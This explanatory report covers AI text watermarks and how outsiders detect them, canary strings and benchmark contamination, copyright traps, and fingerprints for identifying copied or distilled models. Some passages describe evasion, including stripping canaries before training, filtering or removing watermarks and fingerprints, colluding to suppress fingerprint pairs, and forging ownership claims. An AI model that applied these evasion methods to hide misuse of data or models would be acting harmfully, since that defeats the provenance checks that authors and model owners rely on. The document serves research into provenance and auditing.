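A company might have commercial reasons to mark its outputs without telling anyone. Nearly 30 percent of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in April 2023 said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to internal documents described in a press report that Willison (2024) quotes. How long the mark stayed secret would depend partly on whether outsiders could find it.

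Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, developed tests that need only prompts and answers. They made one for each of three common families of watermark:

- Green lists make the model's preferences depend on the last few tokens. The tester asks it to complete sentences such as "I bought 7 7 7" with one of four fruits, varying the verb and the digit. If the digit shifts the choice of fruit in the same way after every verb, a watermark is the likely cause.
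- Some watermarks draw their random choices from a fixed list, starting at a random place each time. A list with 256 starting places allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt. If the tester sends the same prompt 1,000 times, only about 251 different answers should come back, whereas an unmarked model would almost never repeat itself.
- Other watermarks switch themselves off when the preceding tokens have occurred before. The tester compares the model's choice between two fruits after new and repeated text.

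On seven open models, the tests found the watermarks they were designed for and raised no false alarms in the main experiments. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the first test cost less than $3 on average and the others between a few cents and 30 cents. They then tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermarks. Those models could still have been watermarked, because a company could have used a new kind of watermark, and the tests aren't guaranteed to find even a familiar kind. The tests also wouldn't find the undetectable kind that Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved possible, though Gloaguen and colleagues considered that design not yet practical.

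Anthropic's announcement let researchers test a large commercial model that was supposed to be watermarked. In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the green-list test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never found a mark (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). One possible explanation is that SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few tokens before it have already occurred. If Claude's software also counts tokens in the prompt, then digits the model copies from the prompt are a repetition, and the fruit it names next carries no mark. When Desyatirikov changed the watermark on an open model to count the prompt too, the test stopped working, although the watermark was still active elsewhere in the text.

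Desyatirikov then redesigned the test. The prompt showed a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked the model to write it without spaces, then pick a fruit. This way, the unspaced number first appeared in the model's answer. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. The table shows how many percentage points the share of a model's most common fruit moved as the last digit changed.

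| Model | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 (marked) | Not repeated |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 (unmarked) | 47 (marked) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 (unmarked) | 13 (marked) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Not tested | 48 (marked) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 39 (marked) |

The September result for Fable is not enough on its own, though it looks convincing. Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also shifted by as much as 59 points in the same test because it associated certain digits with certain fruits.

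Sonnet 5 provides better evidence. Anthropic began to list it as marked between the two rounds of testing. Its answers to identical prompts then changed in nearly the same pattern as Fable's, with no refusals. A watermark with shared keys explains this well. However, Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern after Anthropic listed it as marked, and this remains unexplained. Anthropic warns that its mark may be unreliable when users change certain settings, but Desyatirikov used the defaults.

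Researchers who keep a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts could notice if a company later added a watermark without announcing it. They would have no unmarked answers for comparison if the model carried the watermark from launch, and they could be misled if the company changed the model in other ways when it added the watermark.

The test might also provide some evidence about user tracking, although Nemecek and colleagues think no outside experiment can. If two unrelated customers ran it and found the same pattern, it would be unlikely that each customer had a completely separate key. But the test could miss a weak individual mark alongside the shared one, so an audit would still be necessary.

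### Suspected, hidden and announced marks

In 2025 the company Rumi Technologies noticed narrow no-break spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. These characters look like ordinary spaces but have a different character code, and Rumi suspected they were a watermark. OpenAI replied that the characters were "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", a training method that rewards a model for good answers. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* found their regular placement hard to explain by chance.

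Regular placement doesn't show intent, however. Typesetters use such spaces to keep a number and its unit on one line, and a model can learn to do the same. The spaces would also make a poor watermark, because anyone can delete them with search-and-replace. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible, but outsiders had no way to confirm it.

A year later, users found a hidden mark that a company really had put in its software. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, versions of Anthropic's coding tool released from 2 April 2026 checked whether users who connected through a proxy were in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. The tool reported the result to Anthropic by making barely visible changes to the instructions it sent with each request. Malwarebytes says a developer known as Thereallo found a function that altered the characters in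 the line "Today's date is 2026‑06‑30." The Decoder reports that Anthropic withdrew the feature after an outcry.

Users' computers sent this mark to the company, and nobody reading Claude's answers would have seen it. It lasted only about three months because the code that made it ran on those computers, where users could take it apart. The software that watermarks Claude's text runs on Anthropic's servers, which users can't inspect.

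Six weeks after that discovery, Anthropic published its assurance that the text watermark identified nobody. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that the company had first disclosed the watermark on a help page rather than in a product announcement. Nemecek and colleagues describe the reaction. Users complained that the watermark damaged Claude's writing and secretly identified them, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Some called it trivial to remove, others inescapable. A tool advertised as removing it received more than 10,000 endorsements within a week on GitHub, a site for sharing software, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

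Nemecek and colleagues could test the complaint about quality only on open models with the public version of SynthID-Text. For 500 prose prompts, the watermark changed the writing no more than a different random seed did. For code, one model solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems with the watermark, and the other showed no loss. The complaint was therefore mostly unfounded for this method, but the tests don't settle whether it holds for Claude. The complaint about identification remained unresolved because Anthropic had offered only its own assurance.

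The watermark can mark human text that Claude has edited, as critics complained and Anthropic had acknowledged. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press officer whose press release looks AI-generated after Claude has tidied it. Stan adds that EU law lets a publisher release an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if a named person takes responsibility for it, while an email proofread by AI may carry a hidden mark.

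Claude users can't switch the watermark off. An exemption for proofreading would be fairer to people who write their own text, but the software would have to recognise proofreading, and a student could disguise a request for a whole essay as an edit to a few notes. A company that wants its watermark to deter cheating can't let users opt out, but it can tell them before they start that the mark exists, that asking the model for edits may add it to their own writing, and who can test for it.

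## Canary strings in test and training data

Canary strings go into data that a developer might use to train a model, not into the model's output as watermarks do. Researchers put canary strings mostly in benchmarks, the sets of test questions used to compare models. Many benchmarks are on public websites, and developers collect much of the web as training data. A model that has trained on the questions may score well because it has memorised the answers, a problem known as contamination.

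Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models and found that scores rose with the number of copies. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives a commercial example. OpenAI reported a record score for GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Later checks found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was tested on and none of the more recent ones.

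### One public string with two uses

The best-known canary string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks that researchers released in 2022. It is an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups, like the invented example 7d1f03ac-52b9-4e60-9c18-a4f0e67b2d35. The BIG-bench task files include the string, with a notice that benchmark data should never appear in training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on an online forum, discussions of the benchmark were also meant to include it. Many later benchmarks have longer strings that contain the BIG-bench one, so a developer who filters for the original also removes those benchmarks.

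The string's first use is to let developers search the documents they have collected before training and drop every one that contains it. The search takes little compute and hardly ever removes a document by mistake, because those 32 digits are very unlikely to appear by chance.

*Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes the second use, which is to check whether a finished model can reproduce the string. There are more than 10³⁶ possible identifiers, so a model that gives the right one without searching the web almost certainly had it in its training data.

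Filtering works only if the string is public, because a developer can't search for a string it has never seen. It also depends on developers cooperating and on people copying the string along with the questions. Someone who pastes a test question into a forum usually leaves the string out.

Publishing the string makes the second use less reliable. A model may know the string from blog posts that quote it, without having trained on any test questions. A developer can also delete the string from each file and train on the rest, producing a model that has seen the whole test but can't recite the string. If a model recites the string, that is good evidence that the developer didn't remove every page containing it, but weaker evidence that the model trained on the test. If a model can't recite the string, that is very weak evidence that it didn't train on the test.

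### Models that recite the string

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses in a footnote that parts of BIG-bench were "inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI found this in its own contamination check and left BIG-bench out of the results it reported.

jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relayed tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base (GPT-4 before it was trained as a chatbot) both reproduced the string. The testers also tried 19 of the benchmark's tasks on GPT-4-base, which reproduced large portions of code from four of them without error. This is much stronger evidence of contamination than the string alone, because a model could have learned the string from a page that quotes it but doesn't contain the code.

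*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus to the list, along with two models released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reports that Dave Orr confirmed Google filters its training data by searching for test contents rather than the canary string. A page that quotes the string but no test questions would pass that filter, so Gemini could recite the canary even if Google had removed every question.

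The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that the company filters by canary strings, but it doesn't explain how this one got through. An exact search would miss a string that a web page had broken across two lines, but outsiders can't tell whether something like that happened.

### Filtering by content

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's approach is the weaker one because Google may not think of every benchmark, and because the web also contains transcripts of models working through test problems and experts debating the answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the filter is stronger than a search for the string, since it looks for test questions with or without a canary, and that it should catch the transcripts and debates as well. The commenter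 would still have preferred to use both methods. That seems right, because a search for the string misses questions copied without it, and a search for known questions misses benchmarks the developer has never heard of.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a filter that looks for runs of words that a training document shares with a test question. It ignores runs shorter than five tokens and removes the document if the remaining runs add up to more than half the question. If a web page shares runs of 20, 14 and 3 tokens with a 60-token question, the filter ignores the run of 3, counts 34 tokens, and removes the page because 34 is more than 30. The filter caught an English training example that matched an Urdu test question, because the two differed only in the language of their instructions. A thoroughly reworded copy of a test question could still get past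 it.

Questions that get past the filter can become more common in the training data than they were on the web. Developers often use a classifier to keep only the best-written documents. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a French and English model, found that some of these classifiers rank test questions very highly. If a developer keeps the top 5 percent of documents and a leaked question is among them, its share of the data grows about twentyfold.

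### A canary that only its author knows

A dataset's author can instead insert a random string without telling anyone what it is for. Developers can't search for it, and bloggers have no reason to quote it, so a trace of it in a model is evidence that the model was trained on the dataset or a copy of it. Developers can't use a secret string to filter out the dataset, but the author can include a public string as well. If a developer deletes the public string and trains on the rest, the secret string will still be in the training data.

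Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a way to measure whether a model has memorised such a string. They wanted to help developers find out whether their own models would reveal private data such as credit card numbers. The tester lists every string the author could have chosen, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and looks up the position of the real one:

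exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

A canary of nine random digits has 10⁹ possible values, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the real number ranks first, we subtract log₂(1), which is 0, so the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, it would be about 20 bits. A model that had never seen the canary would have a 50% chance of ranking it in the top half of the list, where the exposure is 1 bit or more.

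The measure also gives a false positive rate. Without memorisation, the chance of an exposure of at least *k* bits is 2^(−*k*), so at least 10 bits would occur about once in 1,000 tests and at least 30 bits about once in a billion. An author who plants 100 canaries should expect the highest exposure among them to reach 6 or 7 bits by chance, and so has to report the results for all 100.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the canary "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model gave that number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so someone who only used the model to complete the sentence would probably have missed the canary.

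The tester needs the model's probabilities for text the tester chooses. Ranking a billion candidates is slow, but a sample is often enough. If the model gives the canary a higher probability than each of 1,000 random alternatives, the canary's exposure is probably around 10 bits or more.

How well the test works depends heavily on how often the canary appears. Four copies were enough for a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences to memorise a canary completely. Carlini and colleagues also trained Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, on over a billion sequences. Even a canary with 10,000 copies reached an exposure of only 10, and the rarest canaries left no measurable trace. A string that occurs once in a dataset could easily leave no trace either, though newer and larger models tend to memorise more. Researchers still measure exposure, for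 example in *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add streets that didn't exist so they could recognise copies of their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea with books. They had a language model write odd sequences of 25 to 100 tokens, inserted each into a different book up to 1,000 times, and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

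To test for a trap, they measured how improbable the sequence was under CroissantLLM and divided this by the same measure for a second model that had not seen it. The division corrects for sequences that any model would predict easily. A low ratio suggests that the sequence was in the training data. They ran the test on traps they had inserted and on similar ones they had not. The table shows how often a randomly chosen inserted trap got a lower ratio than a randomly chosen unused one, where guessing would give 0.5.

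| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Only the longest and most repeated traps worked reasonably well, and even their score of 0.75 is too low to prove anything about a single book. Existing methods that don't use traps scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the same task, so the traps did help. But 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap add up to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the study, which novelists are unlikely to accept. A news site could spread the copies over many articles, in parts of the page that readers don't see. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in a web page this way and confirmed that a common web crawler collected it.

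A developer can remove such traps without knowing about them, because many developers delete long passages that occur more than once. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, therefore changed a few tokens in each copy. If the changes are well spread out, the copies rarely share a run of 50 tokens, a common threshold for deletion. Ten identical copies of a 100-token trap scored 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the score to 0.87, while a single copy scored 0.59. These scores are higher than those in the table partly because Shilov and colleagues gave an existing model a short round of extra training on the books. The results don't show that ten copies would be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

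Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their method makes it easier for dishonest developers to evade it. They also released the traps from their experiment. Other authors can't reuse those traps, but anyone can generate new ones. The secret is the particular sequence, much like a watermark key. An author who presents a trap in court reveals that sequence, and developers can then delete it from later training data, so authors would be wise to plant several traps and reveal one at a time.

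### Rephrased test questions

Authors of benchmarks can't fill their tests with nonsense, but they can use the wording of the questions as the marker. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, propose the following procedure:

1. A language model rewrites every question several times. Each version has a green-list watermark with a different key.
2. The author publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private.
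3. When a new model comes out, the author measures its perplexity on each version. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text easy to predict.
4. For each question, the author subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the published one.

A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark has no reason to favour the published wording, so the differences should average about zero. The test statistic is

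*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*),

where *d* is the average difference, *s* the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of questions. Suppose the published versions score 0.1 lower on average and *s* is 0.8. With 100 questions, *t* is −1.25, which chance alone would produce about one time in nine. With 600 questions, *t* is about −3.1, and the probability falls to roughly 1 in 900.

The private versions have to be rewrites too. Models tend to predict machine-written text more easily than human writing, so comparing the original questions with rewrites could suggest contamination where there was none, or hide real contamination.

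Rastogi and colleagues tested the method on a model with a billion parameters. They continued its training on 6.7 billion tokens that included four well-known benchmarks once each. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001 percent of the data. The *p*-values for these benchmarks ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007, compared with 0.001 to 0.02 when the rewrites had no watermark. On benchmarks the model had not been trained on, the test gave no false positives at the usual threshold of 0.05.

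The rewrites hardly changed the benchmarks' difficulty. On a trivia test, one model correctly answered 52.7 percent of the original questions and 51.9 percent of the rewritten ones. Another kind of hidden marker, which replaces letters with lookalike characters, cut its score to 23.6 percent.

This test is far more sensitive than a copyright trap because it combines weak evidence from hundreds of questions. But the experiment was small, and commercial models train on perhaps a thousand times as much text. The method also can't help with benchmarks that are already public, and a developer that rewords its training data would probably weaken the signal.

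Like exposure and copyright traps, the test needs the model's probabilities for a given text. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but many companies don't offer them for their commercial models. An author who suspects such a company would need its help, so authors who use a secret marker may still depend on the developer. Model owners can use secret prompts in a similar way to recognise copies of their own models.

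### Keeping the whole test private

Questions kept within a small group can't end up in training data by accident, so the test needs no canary. A private test also avoids the problem that models with web search can find leaked answers while taking a public test. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after finding three more cases in which the model had reached answers this way.

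The disadvantage of a private test is that only its owner and the people the owner chooses can check the questions for mistakes, which even careful authors make. OpenAI created the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of those problems that still found faulty tests. Anyone could have done that audit, because the problems were public.

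Running a private test also usually requires one side to give the other something it could misuse. If the evaluator sends the questions to the company's servers, the company could keep them for training. Companies have promised not to log the questions and have signed contracts saying so, but an evaluator can't easily check that they comply. If the company gives the evaluator the model instead, the evaluator could copy it.

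In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the model and the questions are both loaded into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and from the institute itself. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

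| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public test with a canary | Everyone | The developer, to filter its training data |
| Private test on the developer's servers | The evaluator, and the developer if it looks | The evaluator, to ask and grade fairly, and the developer, not to keep the questions |
| Private test on the evaluator's computers | The evaluator | The evaluator, to ask and grade fairly |
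| Private test in an enclave | The evaluator | The evaluator, to ask and grade fairly, and the makers and operators of the enclave |

The enclave protects the questions better than a promise does, but it makes the evaluator's fairness more important, because a company that can't see the answers can't show that they were graded wrongly. In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the enclave's technical safeguards to protect the questions from Google, whose model they were testing. A second evaluator with access to the questions and answers could check the grading.

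A benchmark's author can also publish a random half of the questions with a canary and keep the other half private. Critics can then judge the quality of the public half, and the difference between a model's scores on the two halves estimates contamination. With 500 questions in each half, a model that gets 80 percent of the public questions right and 70 percent of the private ones has a gap of almost four standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance. This comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. But unless the private test runs in an enclave or on the evaluator's own computers, the model's developer can collect the questions the first time anyone uses them.

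## Fingerprints that identify copied models

A dataset's author can plant a secret string to find out who trains on the data. The owner of a model can plant secret prompts in the model itself to find out who is running a copy. Disputes over copied models involve three different questions:

- Is the suspect model the same set of weights? Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. An examiner who has both files can simply compare them, but someone who has stolen a model usually runs it behind a chat service, where the owner can only send prompts and read the answers.
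- Did someone fine-tune the suspect from those weights? Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training. It changes the weights slightly, so the two files no longer match exactly.
- Did a developer train the suspect on the original's outputs? This is called distillation, and the two models are the teacher and the student. The student has weights of its own, so comparing them with the teacher's reveals little.

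### Planting secret prompts

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, plant pairs of prompts and answers in a model before its owner shares it:

1. A language model writes the beginning of an ordinary sentence, such as "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role".
2. The software ranks the possible next tokens by the probability the owner's model gives them. It skips the top ones that together make up 80 percent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. Here it picked "as", although "in" would be the obvious word.
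3. The owner fine-tunes the model to continue that sentence with that token. To protect its other abilities, the owner mixes in ordinary text from the original model and keeps averaging the new weights with the old ones.
4. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it some of the sentence beginnings and counts how often it gives the planted answer.

An unrelated model will give some of these answers by coincidence. But its favourite continuation can be at most one of the three candidates, and only the owner knows which one the software picked. The chance of a match is therefore at most one in three per pair, however similar the two models are. If the owner tests *M* pairs and *m* of them match, the probability of at least that many coincidental matches is no more than

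exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/3)²).

With 100 pairs, an unrelated model should match at most 33 on average. If 60 match, the formula gives a probability of exp(−14.2), or about 1 in 1.5 million. The real figure is probably much lower, because the original model gave the planted answers an average probability of only 1.4 percent before fine-tuning.

### How many pairs survive fine-tuning

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Earlier methods could plant a few hundred at most. They also fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. After this, 77 percent of the pairs survived in a model with 1,024 planted, and over 60 percent (about 5,000) survived in a model with 8,192. When the planted answers were completely random words, only 9 percent of 1,024 pairs survived.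 Averaging a marked model equally with Meta's chat version left 61 percent of 1,024 pairs intact.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) later found, in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, that a standing instruction such as "talk like a pirate" cut the success rate of these pairs to below 10 percent. A different training option restored the rate to about 90 percent, but the model then followed ordinary instructions less reliably.

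Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, planted six kinds of fingerprint in a model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on four datasets and separately trained student models on its answers.

| Fingerprint | Fine-tunings survived, out of 4 | Found in any student model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs (Nasery and colleagues) | 0 | No |
| Watermark limited to one subject | 1 | No |
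| Chain & Hash, 10 pairs | 2 | No |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, 8 pairs | 3 | No |
| Links between turns of a conversation | 4 | No |
| Patterns of meaning (their own method) | 4 | Yes |

The zero in the first row doesn't refute the 77 percent that Nasery and colleagues measured, because Sun and colleagues planted every fingerprint with the same training method, which updates only a small set of added weights, and each result is a single pass or fail on one small model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all its marked models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning. Survival depends on how the owner plants the fingerprint and on the data used afterwards. Owners can measure it by fine-tuning a copy before they release the model. Failing to find a fingerprint in a suspected copy is weak evidence that the model wasn't copied.

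### Every test uses up secrets

A planted pair stops working once the people running copies know about it, because a simple filter can catch the prompt and change the answer without any retraining. Even a private test is risky, since the suspect's server receives the prompts and its operator can search the logs for them after being accused. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume that a pair is public after one use. An owner with 5,000 surviving pairs who uses 100 in each test can run 50 tests, while an owner with ten pairs may get only one.

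A fingerprint can also cover a whole subject. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) trains a model to watermark only its answers on one subject. Any question about that subject can then serve as a test, so there are no fixed prompts to use up. The subject must stay secret because a host who knew it could refuse questions about it, though doing so would annoy the host's customers.

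An owner who shares a model with many companies can give each copy a different set of pairs to find out which company leaked it. But companies that pool their copies can compare the answers and suppress any that differ. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to each copy at random. Suppose there are 2,048 pairs and each copy has a 24.3 percent chance of getting any one of them. Three companies that work together will then have about 29 pairs in common, and comparing answers won't reveal these because all three copies answer them the same way. An innocent company's copy will contain only about 7 of the 29. In simulations with 2,048 copies, this method nearly always identified at least one of the three companies.

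### Committing in advance

Anyone can ask a model a question, write down its answer and call the pair a fingerprint. An owner therefore has to show that they chose the pairs before seeing the suspect's answers. They can do this with a commitment. Before releasing the model, the owner combines each pair with a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the prompts. In a dispute, the owner discloses some of the pairs with their random numbers and keeps the rest secret. Anyone can then recompute the hashes of the disclosed pairs to confirm that the owner had those pairs when the hashes were published.

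The owner shouldn't choose which pairs to disclose. If the owner commits to 1,000 pairs and an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance of matching each, about ten will match by coincidence, and disclosing only those ten would look like a perfect score. If a judge draws 20 of the pairs at random instead, an unrelated model will most likely match none.

Chain & Hash, which Russinovich and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also stops the owner from choosing which answer goes with each question. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, software hashes the question together with all ten questions and the full list of answers. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines the answer. The owner then trains the model to give these answers. Changing one word in one question reassigns all ten answers.

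The method is public, and Russinovich and colleagues assume that an attacker knows everything about it except the prompts. To claim a model, the owner presents the questions, the answers and the hash function, and the suspect has to give at least two of the ten expected answers. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each one, the probability that it passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

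or about 1 in 22,000. A true copy that gives each answer 90 percent of the time will almost certainly pass.

This calculation applies to a single round of questions. After fine-tuning, a copy may need several rounds before it gives two of the answers. In the worst case that Russinovich and colleagues tested, an owner needed 270 rounds to be 99 percent sure of success. But with the same 1 in 1,000 chance per answer, an unrelated model would pass within 270 rounds about 72 percent of the time. Owners therefore have to fix the number of rounds in advance and include it in the false positive rate.

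Another drawback is that checking one answer requires all ten questions, since they all go into the hash. A single public claim therefore uses up the whole set, and an owner who expects several disputes should plant several sets.

### False claims of ownership

Most research on fingerprints assumes an honest owner and a dishonest suspect. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can craft inputs that make independently trained models give the responses that are supposed to prove theft. These inputs often work on models the accuser has never seen, because models trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes.

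A date stamp doesn't solve this problem. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed that owners register their secret keys with a third party, and that people treat any unregistered claim as forged. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how an accuser could get around this. The accuser crafts a fingerprint that is likely to work on other people's models and registers it along with a model of their own. When a competitor later releases an independent model, the accuser has both an earlier registration and a matching test.

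Chain & Hash makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Russinovich and colleagues calculate a negligible probability, (1/256)¹⁰, of guessing all ten answers, but their rule requires only two. An accuser could find questions to which a model already gives answers from the list. Each set of ten would then have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing, and the accuser could reshuffle the questions and recompute the hashes until one did, which would take a computer well under a second. A commitment made before the suspect model's release prevents the accuser from searching on that model, though they could still search on a similar one. Requiring eight matches instead of two would make the search impractical, but would also miss more fine-tuned copies.

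Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims to a model by going back to the earliest public version. Suppose one company publishes a fingerprinted model, a second fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two companies can each show their own fingerprint in the final model. The first company wins by showing that its fingerprint is in the second company's version too.

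A judge can accept secret prompts only if the rules of the test are public. They should specify:

- when the accuser had to commit to the pairs, and how software chose the answers;
- who selects the pairs for the test, and how many matches and rounds it allows;
- which unrelated models must take the same test as a comparison.

The accused can then challenge the procedure without seeing the unused prompts. The comparison with unrelated models is especially useful because it can expose a fingerprint that also matches models that were not copied.

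### Fingerprints that need no secret

Some fingerprints are properties a model already has, so the owner doesn't have to plant or hide anything. The strongest of these come from the weights. A thief can disguise a table of weights without changing the model's behaviour by reordering or rotating the table and making matching changes elsewhere. But this doesn't change the table's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and the related eigenvalues. In its tests on the open model Llama2-7B, the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning badly damaged the model's performance.

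Anyone can compare the weights of two models if both sets are downloadable. If a model is available only through a chat service, the examiner needs the operator's cooperation or a court order to access its weights. An independent expert could then compare the two sets of weights in confidence.

Other methods use only a model's outputs. Nasery and colleagues mention one that infers the width of a model's last layer from the probabilities its service returns, and others that train a classifier to tell models apart by their writing. Width is better for ruling out a copy than for proving one, because unrelated models can have the same width. Similar writing is also ambiguous, because two developers may have trained on the same web pages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compares several output-based methods on a benchmark of 149 models based on seven pre-trained ones. Researchers can use such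 a benchmark to measure how often a method mistakes unrelated models for related ones, which they can't do if an accuser keeps its prompts private.

Because these tests are public, the accused can repeat them, and the owner can run them as often as they like. But a thief can also run them and keep changing a stolen model until it passes as unrelated.

### Watermark traces in student models

A student model isn't trained on the secret prompts, so it usually doesn't learn the planted answers. But it may learn the teacher's watermark, which is present throughout the text it trains on. In a green-list scheme, the teacher chooses green words more often than chance, and a student that imitates the teacher picks up a weaker form of this preference. The owner can check for it by having the student write new text and using the key to count the green words.

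Sander and Fernandez (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, called this effect radioactivity because radioactive material contaminates what it touches. They could detect it in student models with open weights when as little as 5 percent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked (*p* < 0.00001).

The owner can make up for a weak trace by testing more text. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, but 52 percent of the student's tokens are green. In 200 tokens, that is only four extra green tokens, which could easily be chance. In about 11,000 tokens, which the student can generate in minutes, the same rate gives a *p*-value of 0.00001.

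*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found two limits to the method. A student model loses a learned watermark if its developer later fine-tunes it on ordinary text, and it needs many more examples to learn a watermark that hardly distorts the teacher's word choices. The watermarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have announced are of this second kind, so they may leave only faint traces in copied models.

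A clear trace would show that marked text was in the student's training data, but not how it got there. People post chatbot answers on the web, and a developer could collect them without opening an account with the teacher's owner. A strong trace might also cause the owner's text detector to attribute the student's own writing to the teacher.

Another way to mark a student is with patterns of meaning. Sun and colleagues trained a model to follow secret patterns in the conclusions of its mathematical answers, such as a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The words and grammar can vary as long as these relations stay the same. In their test, an examiner asks a suspect 100 new mathematics questions and claims a match if more than 22 of the conclusions follow the patterns. When 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples were answers to mathematics questions, 57 of its conclusions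 followed the patterns. The test detected no match when the training examples included no mathematics answers. An owner would therefore have to mark answers on a subject that a copier is likely to ask about.

### The 2026 distillation disputes

American companies have so far relied mainly on their own server records to accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

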